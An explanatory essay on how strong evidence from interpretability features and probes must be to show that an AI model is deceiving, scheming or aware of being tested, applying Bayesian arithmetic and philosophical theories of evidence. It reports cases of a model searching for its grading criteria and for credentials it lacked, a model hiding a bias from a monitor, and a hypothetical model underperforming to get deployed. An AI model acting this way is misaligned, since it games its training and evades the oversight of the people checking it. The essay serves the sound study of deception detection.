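# How strong the evidence from an internal feature must be before it shows that an AI model has a property

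## Internal features and what it means for one to be evidence

A large language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers at each of its layers for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work on the inside, look for patterns in those numbers that correlate with something a person can name, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program or a lie. A feature is such a pattern together with the meaning people have attached to it. Features interest safety auditors because a model's output may not reveal whether it is deceiving someone, pursuing a hidden goal or treating its situation as a test. How strong the evidence from a feature must be to show any of these things is both a conceptual question and a measurement question.

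Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training episode in which the model searched the filesystem for files about how its task would be scored, and eventually found some that specified the grading criteria. During the search, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" activated strongly enough that Anthropic's monitoring pipeline flagged the transcript.

The firing could mean that the model was scheming for a mark it had not earned. It could also mean only that the model represented hunting for a marking scheme as something a manipulator does, which does not require a plan to manipulate. Or the feature may respond to file searches and talk of grading in general, in which case its label is wrong. The transcript plainly showed the search, but the motive implied by the label still needs evidence.

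This question became practical when developers began citing internal features in the documents they publish with a model. Anthropic monitored such features at a larger scale than it ever had before, and it cites some as signs that the model had some awareness, while acting, that an action was unsafe or broke rules. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a related tool that Anthropic used to audit an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, before release. With it, Anthropic found cases in which the model apparently thought it was being tested but did not say so.

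### How researchers read a model's activations

An *activation* is the numbers a model computes at one layer while it processes a piece of text. For the word "bridge" in a sentence about San Francisco, each layer produces its own long list of numbers. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself. Most of the tools below rely on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of these numbers that have high values when the concept is relevant.

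*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside a model and for whatever the pattern stands for. In an audit, the word is best kept for the pattern, since that is what an instrument can read. The *property* is what the feature is supposed to be evidence of, such as deception, a particular goal or *evaluation awareness* (when a model treats its situation as a test, whether or not it says so). A feature *fires* when its reading passes a threshold the observer has chosen.

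A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to tell labelled cases apart. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a typical method. The training examples come in pairs, with the model instructed to make statements as an honest person in one and as a dishonest person in the other. The researchers collected the activations at all but the last five tokens of each statement and fitted a logistic regression at every layer. The regression assigns a weight to each entry of the activation, and the weighted sum is the deception score. They kept the layer whose scores best separated honest from dishonest answers on another dataset. The training labels record which kind of person the model was told to pretend to be, so it is unclear whether the probe has learned to recognise deception or only the difference between two instructions.

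A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not need labels to begin with. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength with which that feature is present. Training penalises reconstruction errors and also penalises the strengths, which pushes nearly all of the strengths to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its highest values occur on references to the bridge, while similar bridges and other monuments produce lower values. The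 features come without names, so a person or another model has to look at the passages where a feature is strongest and decide what they have in common. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic mainly started with a list of worrying concepts, built pairs of contrasting examples for each, and picked out the features that corresponded.

An *activation verbalizer* is a language model trained to describe an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it alongside a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and they reward descriptions that make the rebuilding succeed. In one demonstration, they used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". The description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break between the two lines already mentions a rabbit. Descriptions usually get the general theme right, but they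 can contain false details. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, a verbalizer may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

*Steering* means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs, to see how the model's behaviour changes. When Templeton and colleagues held a secrecy feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote out a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. Steering does not always produce the behaviour that a feature's label suggests. Anthropic amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in an episode where Claude Mythos Preview had been searching for credentials it lacked, and the model searched less because it more often stopped and refused.

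### Correlation, representation and presence

An auditor who reports that a deception feature fired may mean that the feature correlates with deception, that the model represents the concept of deception, or that the model is deceiving someone in this case. These claims are different but easy to confuse.

Correlation is the least demanding standard of evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then one can decode refusal from that layer, but this does not show that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer may encode some other concept, such as the request being about weapons, which affects both the activations and the refusal.

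A feature's label does not guarantee that the feature even correlates with what the label describes. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined features from GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs, on transcripts of a game in which models plainly lied. Features with automatically written labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of the deceptive examples. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. Someone who trusted the labels would have mistaken the inactive deception features for evidence of honesty.

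The claim that a model *represents* a property is a claim about how the model works. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property. The third criterion matters for explaining mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun.

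A feature must meet further requirements to count as representing a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires coherence and uniformity in addition to accuracy and use. Coherence means that the candidate beliefs should be consistent with one another, and uniformity means that the representation should work the same way across subjects. These extra requirements matter for audits for lying, because lying is usually defined as asserting something the speaker does not believe.

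Even strong evidence that a feature represents a concept does not show that the model has the corresponding property. A model summarising a spy novel has to represent deception, but it isn't deceiving anyone. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They add that a model might use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that its training has made it harmless. Anthropic had the same problem in its monitoring and discarded groups of flagged transcripts in which a feature had fired only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it.

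Whether a model has a property depends partly on how the property is defined. *Strategic deception* is systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Williams and colleagues observe that jokes, role play, fiction and error all produce false statements without any lie. It is also possible to deceive without saying anything false, by leaving something out. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intent by training probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Their target excludes misleading truths, but it is much easier to label than strategic deception.

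Deception may not have a single internal signature. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats this as an open empirical question, with a default expectation that lower-level kinds of deception run on separate, purpose-built mechanisms. If so, a feature could track one kind of deception closely and miss another entirely.

### From a firing to a probability

How strongly a feature's firing supports the claim that the property is present depends on two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of cases with the property in which the feature fires, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of cases without the property in which it fires. The hit rate divided by the false alarm rate is the *likelihood ratio* of a firing. If the ratio is 1, the feature fires equally often with and without the property, so a firing is not evidence of the property even if the feature's label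 suggests it is.

To measure these rates, researchers need *ground truth*, which means knowing whether each case has the property without relying on the feature under test. One way to get it is to build a *model organism*, a model that researchers train to have a known property. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal. The denial was a lie for one and true for the other. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so someone reading only the text could not have told the lie from the honest denial. One of the probes fired on 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials, a likelihood ratio of about 31.

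Outside such experiments, ground truth can be hard to obtain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot check their readings of evaluation awareness against ground truth, because nobody can observe what a model believes. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found evaluation awareness, voiced or unvoiced, in 7.6% of the turns in its behavioural tests. In about 2,700 turns from internal use, it found unvoiced awareness in seven (roughly 0.3%) and voiced awareness in none. The 0.3% approximates a false alarm rate if the model never actually mistook internal use for a test. The hit rate cannot be calculated from the 7.6%, because nobody knows in how many test turns the model did suspect a test.

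The remaining quantity is the *base rate*: how common the property is among the cases under judgement, before anyone consults the feature. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, combines it with the likelihood ratio:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose that a feature fires in 80% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones, and that one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.01 = 80. The odds of deception are 1 to 999 before we know whether the feature fired. If it fired, we multiply those odds by 80 to get 80 to 999, so the probability of deception is 80 / (80 + 999), or about 7.4%.

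Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive, and the feature fires on 80 of them. It also fires on 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. An auditor who opens all 1,079 flagged transcripts will find 80 deceptive ones. The firing multiplies the odds of deception by 80, which is a strong signal by most standards, but more than nine in ten flagged transcripts are still honest. Philosophers disagree about how far a signal must raise a probability to count as evidence, but they agree on the arithmetic.

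Silence carries information too. The same feature stays quiet in 20% of deceptive transcripts and 99% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. With those two rates held fixed, the base rate does most of the work:

| Base rate of deception | Probability after a firing | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 2.2% |
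| 1 in 2 | 99% | 17% |

The bottom row shows how test results can mislead. Researchers often test detectors on a set in which about half the cases have the property. A firing of this feature would be right 99 times in 100 on such a set, but only about 7 times in 100 at the same threshold where deception is rare. For a similar reason, the usual check on an SAE feature does not give a false alarm rate. Templeton and colleagues measured how reliably the concept was present when a feature was active, and reported that it was harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when the concept is present. The first measurement depends partly on how common the concept was in the texts they sampled, so it cannot simply be carried over to an audit.

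Anthropic describes the grading-criteria episode without giving a hit rate or a false alarm rate for the "strategic manipulation" feature. The base rate is also hard to determine. Manipulation may be rare across all training transcripts but much more common in those where the model searches for its grading criteria. But the false alarm rate is probably higher in that smaller group too, because an innocent search for grading files resembles a manipulative one. An auditor can use either group, as long as the base rate, hit rate and false alarm rate all come from the same one.

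## How far a signal must raise a probability to count as evidence

In the worked example, the feature fires in 80% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones, so its firing raises the probability of deception from 0.1% to about 7.4%. Philosophers who have written about information and evidence would disagree about whether that is evidence of deception. Some of the disagreement is about words, but most of it arises because they were trying to answer different questions. An auditor who cites a feature needs to know which of those questions the audit is meant to answer.

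### Information that makes something certain

Fred Dretske wanted an account of information strong enough to support a theory of knowledge, so he set the bar as high as it can go. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition from his 1981 book. A signal r carries the information that something is F, for a receiver with background knowledge k, if and only if

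P(F | r, k) = 1, while P(F | k) < 1

A fuel gauge carries the information that the tank has fuel only if, given its reading, there is no chance that the tank is empty.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, a lower threshold would let someone have two pieces of information without having their conjunction. If 0.9 were enough, and one feature made it 91% probable that a model was deceiving its user while another made it 91% probable that the model had recognised a test, an auditor would have both pieces of information. But the auditor might not have the information that the model was doing both, since the probability of that could be as low as 82%. Second, small losses would add up along a chain. Dretske thinks that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C must carry the information that A, just as a photocopy of a photocopy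 preserves the original text. In an audit, a verbalizer's description indicates what an activation encodes, and the activation indicates what the model is doing. If each link is at 91%, the conclusion can be at about 83%. Third, he sees no principled place to put a lower threshold. Someone who blindly draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, even though the probability is 94%.

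By this standard, a firing of the example feature does not carry the information that the model is deceiving anyone. A higher base rate doesn't help, because even where half the transcripts are deceptive, the probability after a firing is only 99%. The feature would pass only if its false alarm rate were exactly zero. The hit rate hardly matters, since a feature that fired in just 5% of deceptive transcripts would pass if it never fired in an honest one.

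A perfect record isn't enough either, because Dretske also requires the signal to depend lawfully on what it is about. If all spheres happened to be plastic, he argues, a signal could carry the information that an object is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. Similarly, a feature might respond to secrecy, and every secretive transcript in the test set might happen to be deceptive. The feature would have no false alarms in that set, but it would not carry information about deception.

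The obvious objection to requiring a probability of 1 is that almost no real signal meets this standard. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, calls this the Stringency Problem. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, thinks the requirement is a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. Dretske replies that some possibilities don't count. Someone who hears a doorbell can take for granted that the wires are intact and that no demon is pressing the button. Scarantino is willing to grant this, but he points out that children who ring the bell and run away are common enough to keep the probability of a visitor below 1. Similarly, auditors can reasonably ignore the chance that a disk error made a feature fire, but not the chance that fiction or a summary of someone else's lies did.

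### Information that changes a probability

Scarantino's own proposal does not require certainty. A signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state, relative to some background data. A vervet monkey's eagle alarm carries information about eagles even though the monkeys may sometimes give it when there is no eagle. The example feature easily meets this condition when it is active. It also meets the condition when it is inactive, because its inactivity lowers the probability of deception from 0.1% to 0.02%.

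How strongly a signal supports a claim depends on the background data. An auditor who has already read a passage in which the model writes out its plan to mislead the user will learn almost nothing when a deception feature fires, although they would have learned a lot from it before reading the passage. Background data can even reverse the direction of support. Scarantino recounts an example from the statistician I. J. Good, in which we know that we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 crows, all of them black. The other has 1,000 black crows and one white one. Both also have a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black crow. This is about ten times as likely in the world with the white crow, so seeing a black crow is evidence that *not* all crows are black. A feature for professions of honesty could mislead an auditor in the same way if deceptive models professed their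 honesty more often than honest ones did.

Brian Skyrms, in his book *Signals* (2010), measures how much information a signal carries by comparing probabilities before and after it. For each possible state, he divides the probability after the signal by the probability before it and takes the logarithm to base 2. For a firing of the example feature, this gives:

deception: log₂(0.0741 / 0.001) ≈ 6.2 bits

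honesty: log₂(0.9259 / 0.999) ≈ −0.11 bits

Each bit is a doubling, so the firing doubles the probability of deception a little more than six times, while the probability of honesty barely changes.

Scarantino thinks these numbers are incomplete, because people who receive a signal usually want to know what the world is probably like as well as how far the probabilities have shifted. He recommends giving both, which here means 6.2 bits in favour of deception and a final probability of 7.4%. This seems right for audits, since a reader who saw only "6.2 bits" might think the model was probably deceiving someone, and a reader who saw only "7.4%" might think the feature was useless.

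Counting any change in probability as evidence is a problem because nearly everything qualifies. If a feature fires in 1.1% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones, its firing would raise the probability of deception from a base rate of 0.1% to 0.11%. A feature for long documents would also qualify if deceptive transcripts tended to be longer. Scarantino even accepts accidental correlations. For example, if someone knows that all the coins in a man's pocket happen to be silver, learning that a coin is in the pocket gives them the information that it is silver.

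Scarantino replies that a signal can carry information without doing so reliably. Being in the pocket does correlate with being silver, but nobody should expect the correlation to hold for the next coin. Measuring the information in bits also weakens the objection considerably, since the feature with rates of 1.1% and 1% carries only about 0.14 bits. Scarantino would say that a firing carries information *about* deception, rather than the information *that* the model is deceiving someone, because the second phrase suggests conclusive support. Auditors could usefully adopt this wording.

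### Confirmation and the weight of evidence

Scarantino credits the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with noticing, in 1950, that "the evidence confirms the hypothesis" has two meanings. It can mean that the hypothesis is highly probable given the evidence, which Carnap called *firmness*, or that the evidence raises the hypothesis's probability, which he called *increase in firmness*.

After the feature fires, deception is much more probable than before but still unlikely. Honesty is slightly less probable but remains firm at 92.6%. One auditor could therefore say that the evidence confirms deception and another that it confirms honesty, and each would be right in one of Carnap's senses. Firmness alone is a poor test of evidence, because a hypothesis can be firm given an irrelevant fact. If a transcript has an even number of words, the probability that it is honest is still 99.9%, but the word count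 did not raise that probability.

Good proposed a measure of increase in firmness that differs from Skyrms's. His *weight of evidence*, which he presented in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, the logarithms simply add:

log odds after the signal = log odds before the signal + weight of evidence

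Good measured evidence in decibans, a unit he took from Alan Turing. A value in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds or likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 999 on deception come to about −30 decibans, and even odds come to zero. The firing adds 19, which leaves deception at −11. A signal would need to add 30 decibans, a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, to make deception as likely as not.

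In base 2 the weight of a firing is 6.3 bits, which looks almost the same as Skyrms's 6.2. The two agree only because deception is rare in the example:

| Base rate of deception | Probability after a firing | Skyrms's measure | Good's weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 6.2 bits | 6.3 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 5.5 bits | 6.3 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 3.2 bits | 6.3 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 1.0 bits | 6.3 bits |

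On a test set where half the cases are deceptive, a signal can at most double the probability of deception, so by Skyrms's measure it can carry at most one bit in favour of deception, however accurate the feature is. Good's weight depends only on the hit rate and the false alarm rate, so it is the better measure for comparing two features that researchers tested at different base rates.

In *Statistical Evidence* (1997), Richard Royall measures the strength of evidence without using base rates. According to his *law of likelihood*, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under that hypothesis, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. He illustrates the ratios with an urn that contains either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black ones. Someone draws balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Every white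 ball doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn, so three in a row give a ratio of 8 and five give 32. Royall takes 8 as a benchmark for fairly strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence. A firing of the example feature has a ratio of 80, which is between the ratios for six white balls in a row (64) and seven (128).

Fixed benchmarks ignore what is at stake. A likelihood ratio of 80 may be ample reason to reread a transcript but far too low to justify withdrawing a model from use. The benchmarks also ignore how often someone applies them. If the property is absent, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 32 or more will occur at most 1 time in 32. That is reassuring for a single experiment, but across 99,900 honest transcripts it allows about 3,100 false alarms that all count as strong evidence. Royall responds by separating three questions: how to interpret an observation as evidence,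 what to believe and what to do. The benchmarks apply only to the first. To decide what to do, one also needs to know the base rate and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so it means little until the auditor has said what the alternative to deception is. "Honest" covers many kinds of transcript, and the 1% false alarm rate is an average over all of them. Suppose the feature fires in 80% of deceptive transcripts, but also in 40% of honest transcripts in which the model is writing a story about a con artist. The likelihood ratio for deception over this alternative is only 0.80 / 0.40 = 2.

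### Evidence as a good reason to believe

Peter Achinstein, in *The Book of Evidence* (2001), argues that what people want from evidence is a good reason to believe something, and that a mere increase in probability doesn't supply one. Someone who buys one ticket in a lottery of a thousand raises their chance of winning from zero to 1 in 1,000, but the purchase isn't evidence that they will win. Achinstein therefore requires a probability above one half. He also requires an explanatory connection between the evidence and the hypothesis, because a high probability can have nothing to do with the supposed evidence. Given that a man eats a certain breakfast cereal, it is extremely probable that he will not become pregnant, but his breakfast is no evidence of this. The two requirements combine into one condition:

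P(F | signal) × P(explanatory connection | F, signal) > 1/2

The probability of deception after the example feature fires is 7.4%, which is too low whether or not the firing and the deception are connected. The feature would meet the requirement on probability if more than about 1 transcript in 81 were deceptive. If 1 in 10 were deceptive, the probability after a firing would be 90%, and the auditor would also have to be at least 56% confident that, if the model is deceiving someone, the deception and the firing are connected.

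Achinstein allows a connection in which the hypothesis explains the evidence, the evidence explains the hypothesis, or something else explains both. This makes his condition more lenient than it first appears. In the refusal example from Joshi and colleagues, the topic of weapons affects both a model's activations and its decision to refuse. Achinstein could accept those activations as evidence of refusal, although they don't represent refusal.

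A threshold of one half has the same problem with stakes as Royall's benchmarks, and perhaps a worse one. A 7.4% chance that a deployed model is lying to its user is well worth investigating, and it seems perverse to say that the signal behind it is no evidence. The threshold also gives an odd result when signals accumulate. If two independent features each have a likelihood ratio of 80 and both fire, the probability of deception rises to about 86%, so the two firings together are evidence even though neither would be by itself. A defender of Achinstein can reply that each firing is then part of the evidence without being evidence on its own. One half is also less arbitrary than most thresholds, since it guarantees that nothing can be evidence both for a claim and for its denial. But it is still open to Dretske's argument about conjunctions, because two claims can each be 60% probable while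 their conjunction is well below half.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Standard | What it requires of a firing | Result for the example feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | It makes deception certain | Fails, at 7.4% |
| Scarantino | It changes the probability of deception | Passes |
| Skyrms | No threshold; a measure in bits | 6.2 bits in favour of deception |
| Carnap, firmness | Deception is highly probable after it | Fails |
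| Carnap, increase in firmness | Deception is more probable after it than before | Passes |
| Good | No threshold; a weight that adds to the log odds | 19 decibans in favour of deception |
| Royall | A likelihood ratio of 8, or of 32 for strong evidence | Strong evidence, at 80 |
| Achinstein | Probability above one half, with an explanatory connection | Fails, at 7.4% |

All the failures come from standards based on the probability after the firing. Those standards suit someone who has to decide what to believe about one flagged transcript. The likelihood ratio suits someone assessing the feature as a detector of deception, because it doesn't change merely because deception is more or less common. Skyrms's measure suits someone who wants to know how much a firing has changed the probability they started with.

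An auditor who writes that a feature *shows* that a model was deceiving someone is making a claim about the final probability. A likelihood ratio of 80 cannot support that claim without a base rate. The example feature does support the weaker claim that its firing is evidence of deception. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether features are good evidence would go away if people distinguished these two claims.

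### From carrying information to representing something

All these standards apply equally well to smoke as a sign of fire or a fever as a sign of measles. The fever is evidence of measles, but it doesn't represent measles to the patient. Many philosophers hold that a feature *represents* deception only if the system uses the information the feature carries.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) contains an influential version of this requirement. In Harding's summary, a component of a system represents a property when it carries correlational information about the property and this information helps to explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. In a language model the stabilising process is presumably training, though Harding points out that this is complicated by the different objectives of pre-training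 and tuning. This matters for deception because pre-training includes predicting what liars in stories will say. A feature could come to represent deception by helping with that task, and it would then meet Shea's condition even in a model that had never deceived anyone.

Harding's criterion of use is relative to a task. To apply it, she divides a model at one layer and asks whether the upper layers use what the lower layers encoded there. She also limits her account to representations in a system's components, so meeting her criteria for deception would not show that the model as a whole intends to deceive.

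Unless researchers require evidence that a model uses the information they decode, they can easily credit the model with work that their own decoder did. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call this the readout fallacy. In earlier work, researchers had trained a small network to estimate a hidden quantity from two noisy cues, frozen it, and attached it to a larger network that received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, which suggested that the frozen part represented probabilities. But the larger network could have done equally well if the frozen part had only passed its inputs along, because the rest of the network could have done the calculation. A network that had reduced its inputs to probabilities would have discarded the other information in them, so Kalburge and Lengyel also tested whether a decoder could recover the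 raw inputs from the hidden layer. They concluded that the networks had mostly recoded their inputs. A powerful probe on a language model carries the same risk, because the activations contain much of the transcript's content and the probe itself may be computing that the transcript is deceptive.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation into three levels. At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. The retina's output, for example, contains an object's identity, but further processing has to make it explicit. At Level 3, the system must actually use the information. A linear probe that detects deception gives evidence for Level 2,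 assuming later layers could read the information as easily as the probe does, but it can't establish Level 3. Baker and colleagues don't consider the higher levels more correct, since each suits a different kind of research. For an auditor, though, a Level 2 result offers only a possible account of how the model produced its behaviour, and a Level 3 result is needed to show that the model did produce it that way.

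Level 1 also provides no way to say that a representation is mistaken. Baker and colleagues discuss people who see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to outlets, then at Level 1 it correctly represents "a face or something that looks like one". We can say that it misrepresents an outlet only if we assume that its job is to help identify people. Similarly, the example feature fires on 999 honest transcripts out of 99,900. At Level 1 these are not errors, because the feature represents deception or whatever those 999 transcripts have in common. Calling them false alarms *on the model's part* requires a claim about what the feature is for.

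Some authors doubt that anyone can do this for a language model without bringing in their own purposes. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that a state must be able to be wrong by the system's own standards, and that a language model that predicts the next token well is meeting its own standards. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) likewise requires that the system's own organisation register the failure, not just an observer. Wu thinks language models have not clearly acquired such states.

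*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's criterion of misrepresentation as unnecessary, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that criteria tied to a particular task make claims about representation less general, and therefore less useful for explanation. This loss of generality matters for a theory of how language models work, but it matters less for an audit, which usually concerns a particular kind of task anyway. An auditor who learns that a feature represents deception when the model summarises novels should not assume that it does so when the model writes code.

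Any claim that a model is lying involves a claim about what it believes, which raises a further difficulty. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein treat accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as matters of degree, so a representation can be more or less like a belief. They argue that accuracy and coherence are each too weak alone to identify a belief. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes that classified statements of common facts with over 80% accuracy were only 40% to 60% accurate on data that included negated statements. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even,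 but a model shouldn't believe that it is both even and odd. However, being what most Westerners believe is also a fairly coherent property, so coherence alone may not distinguish it from truth.

It is hard to test whether a model uses an internal feature as a belief. If researchers change a model's representation of a noun from plural to singular, they know it should use a singular verb. They can't make such a simple prediction for beliefs, because a belief's effect depends on what the model is trying to do. A model that aims to inform people and a model that aims to deceive them will both do better with true beliefs, but they will behave differently.

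A feature can be evidence without meeting the criterion of use, just as a barometer is good evidence of a coming storm although it plays no part in causing one. Meeting the criterion can, however, give a reason to expect the correlation to last. If a model cannot deceive anyone without a certain feature, the feature will also fire during kinds of deception that nobody has tested, which is a reason to expect the hit rate to hold up. The false alarm rate could still be high, because the model may need the same feature to write a villain's lines.

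## Stating the property and finding cases where the answer is known

Comparing deception with a different alternative explanation lowered the example feature's likelihood ratio from 80 to 2. The ratio also has no definite value until someone defines deception. The word can mean making a false statement, carrying out a reflex learned in training, playing a deceitful character, or deceiving strategically.

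Suppose researchers collect 100 transcripts of each of five kinds and count how often a feature fires:

| Kind of transcript | Firings in 100 |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 80 |
| Playing a deceitful character | 60 |
| Trained reflex to answer wrongly | 10 |
| Honest mistake | 2 |
| True statement | 1 |

If the property is making a false statement, the first four kinds all have it. The feature fires in 152 of those 400 transcripts (38%) and in 1% of the true statements, so the ratio is 38. If the property is strategic deception, the ratio is 80 when the alternative is a true statement, about 4.4 when it is an equal mix of the other four kinds, and 1.3 when it is role play. An auditor could therefore truthfully report a ratio of 80 for a feature that barely distinguishes strategic deception from role play.

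Each definition also needs its own test cases. Researchers can identify false statements by checking facts. They can train a reflex into a model and compare runs with and without its trigger. They can study role play by assigning the model a lying character and then an honest one. To study strategic deception, they need transcripts in which the model misled someone on purpose, and examples of mistakes, reflexes and role play for comparison. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that nobody yet has the necessary examples of strategic deception.

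### Passive, conditioned and tactical deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda adapt a scheme for classifying deception in animals that Mitchell and Thompson introduced in 1986. *Passive* deception is like camouflage. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything, and the insect cannot stop it. *Conditioned* deception responds to circumstances, but through instinct or learned habit. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden, perhaps because it has learned that whining gets the door opened. *Tactical* deception is an action taken because of its effect on someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs because they expect their opponent to fold, and would play differently if they expected a call.

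A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably showing conditioned deception, whereas a model that does badly on a test because it has reasoned that a low score will get it deployed is showing tactical deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda want detectors for tactical deception because a model that understands its situation could use it to defeat the tests themselves. Flattery can also mislead and harm people, but developers can measure it in a model's behaviour and train it away without looking inside the model.

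To tell a habit from a tactic, we need to know what the deceiver would do if its target believed something else. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining, habit is the better explanation. Researchers can test this in a language model by changing the prompt so that the false statement would no longer fool anyone, and checking whether the model still makes it. They can't settle the question from a single transcript, because calling the model's behaviour "strategic" is a claim about what it would have done in other transcripts.

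Mixing the levels in one test set can give misleading results, since reflexes and tactics may have little in common inside the model. If most of the test cases are reflexes, the hit rate could be poor for a feature that fires in every tactical case and excellent for one that detects only reflexes.

### Why the labels may be wrong

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda identify three problems with labelling transcripts as deceptive. The first is that it can be unclear whether the behaviour is strategic. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the loan decisions. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got the bias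 past the monitor. The model may have planned to conceal the bias, or it may have learned a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda would guess that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow.

The second problem is role play. MASK, a benchmark for honesty in language models, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether everything is still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, in a reply that also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but these descriptions suggest that the model was writing fiction. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI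 engineer, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications. This does not prove that the model doubted the scene while playing it, because the question itself may have prompted the doubt.

The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and Gemini then said that it was. When they told Gemini that it could stop roleplaying and asked about its identity, it almost always dropped the characters from MASK but almost never stopped claiming to be Qwen. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed its belief about which model it was. A researcher who knows that Gemini normally identifies itself correctly might mistake such an answer for a lie.

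Another explanation is that Gemini was just obeying its instructions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda reply that the effect disappears if the prompt tells Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. This is some evidence for their view, but an obedient model might also treat "pretend" as an instruction that the user can cancel.

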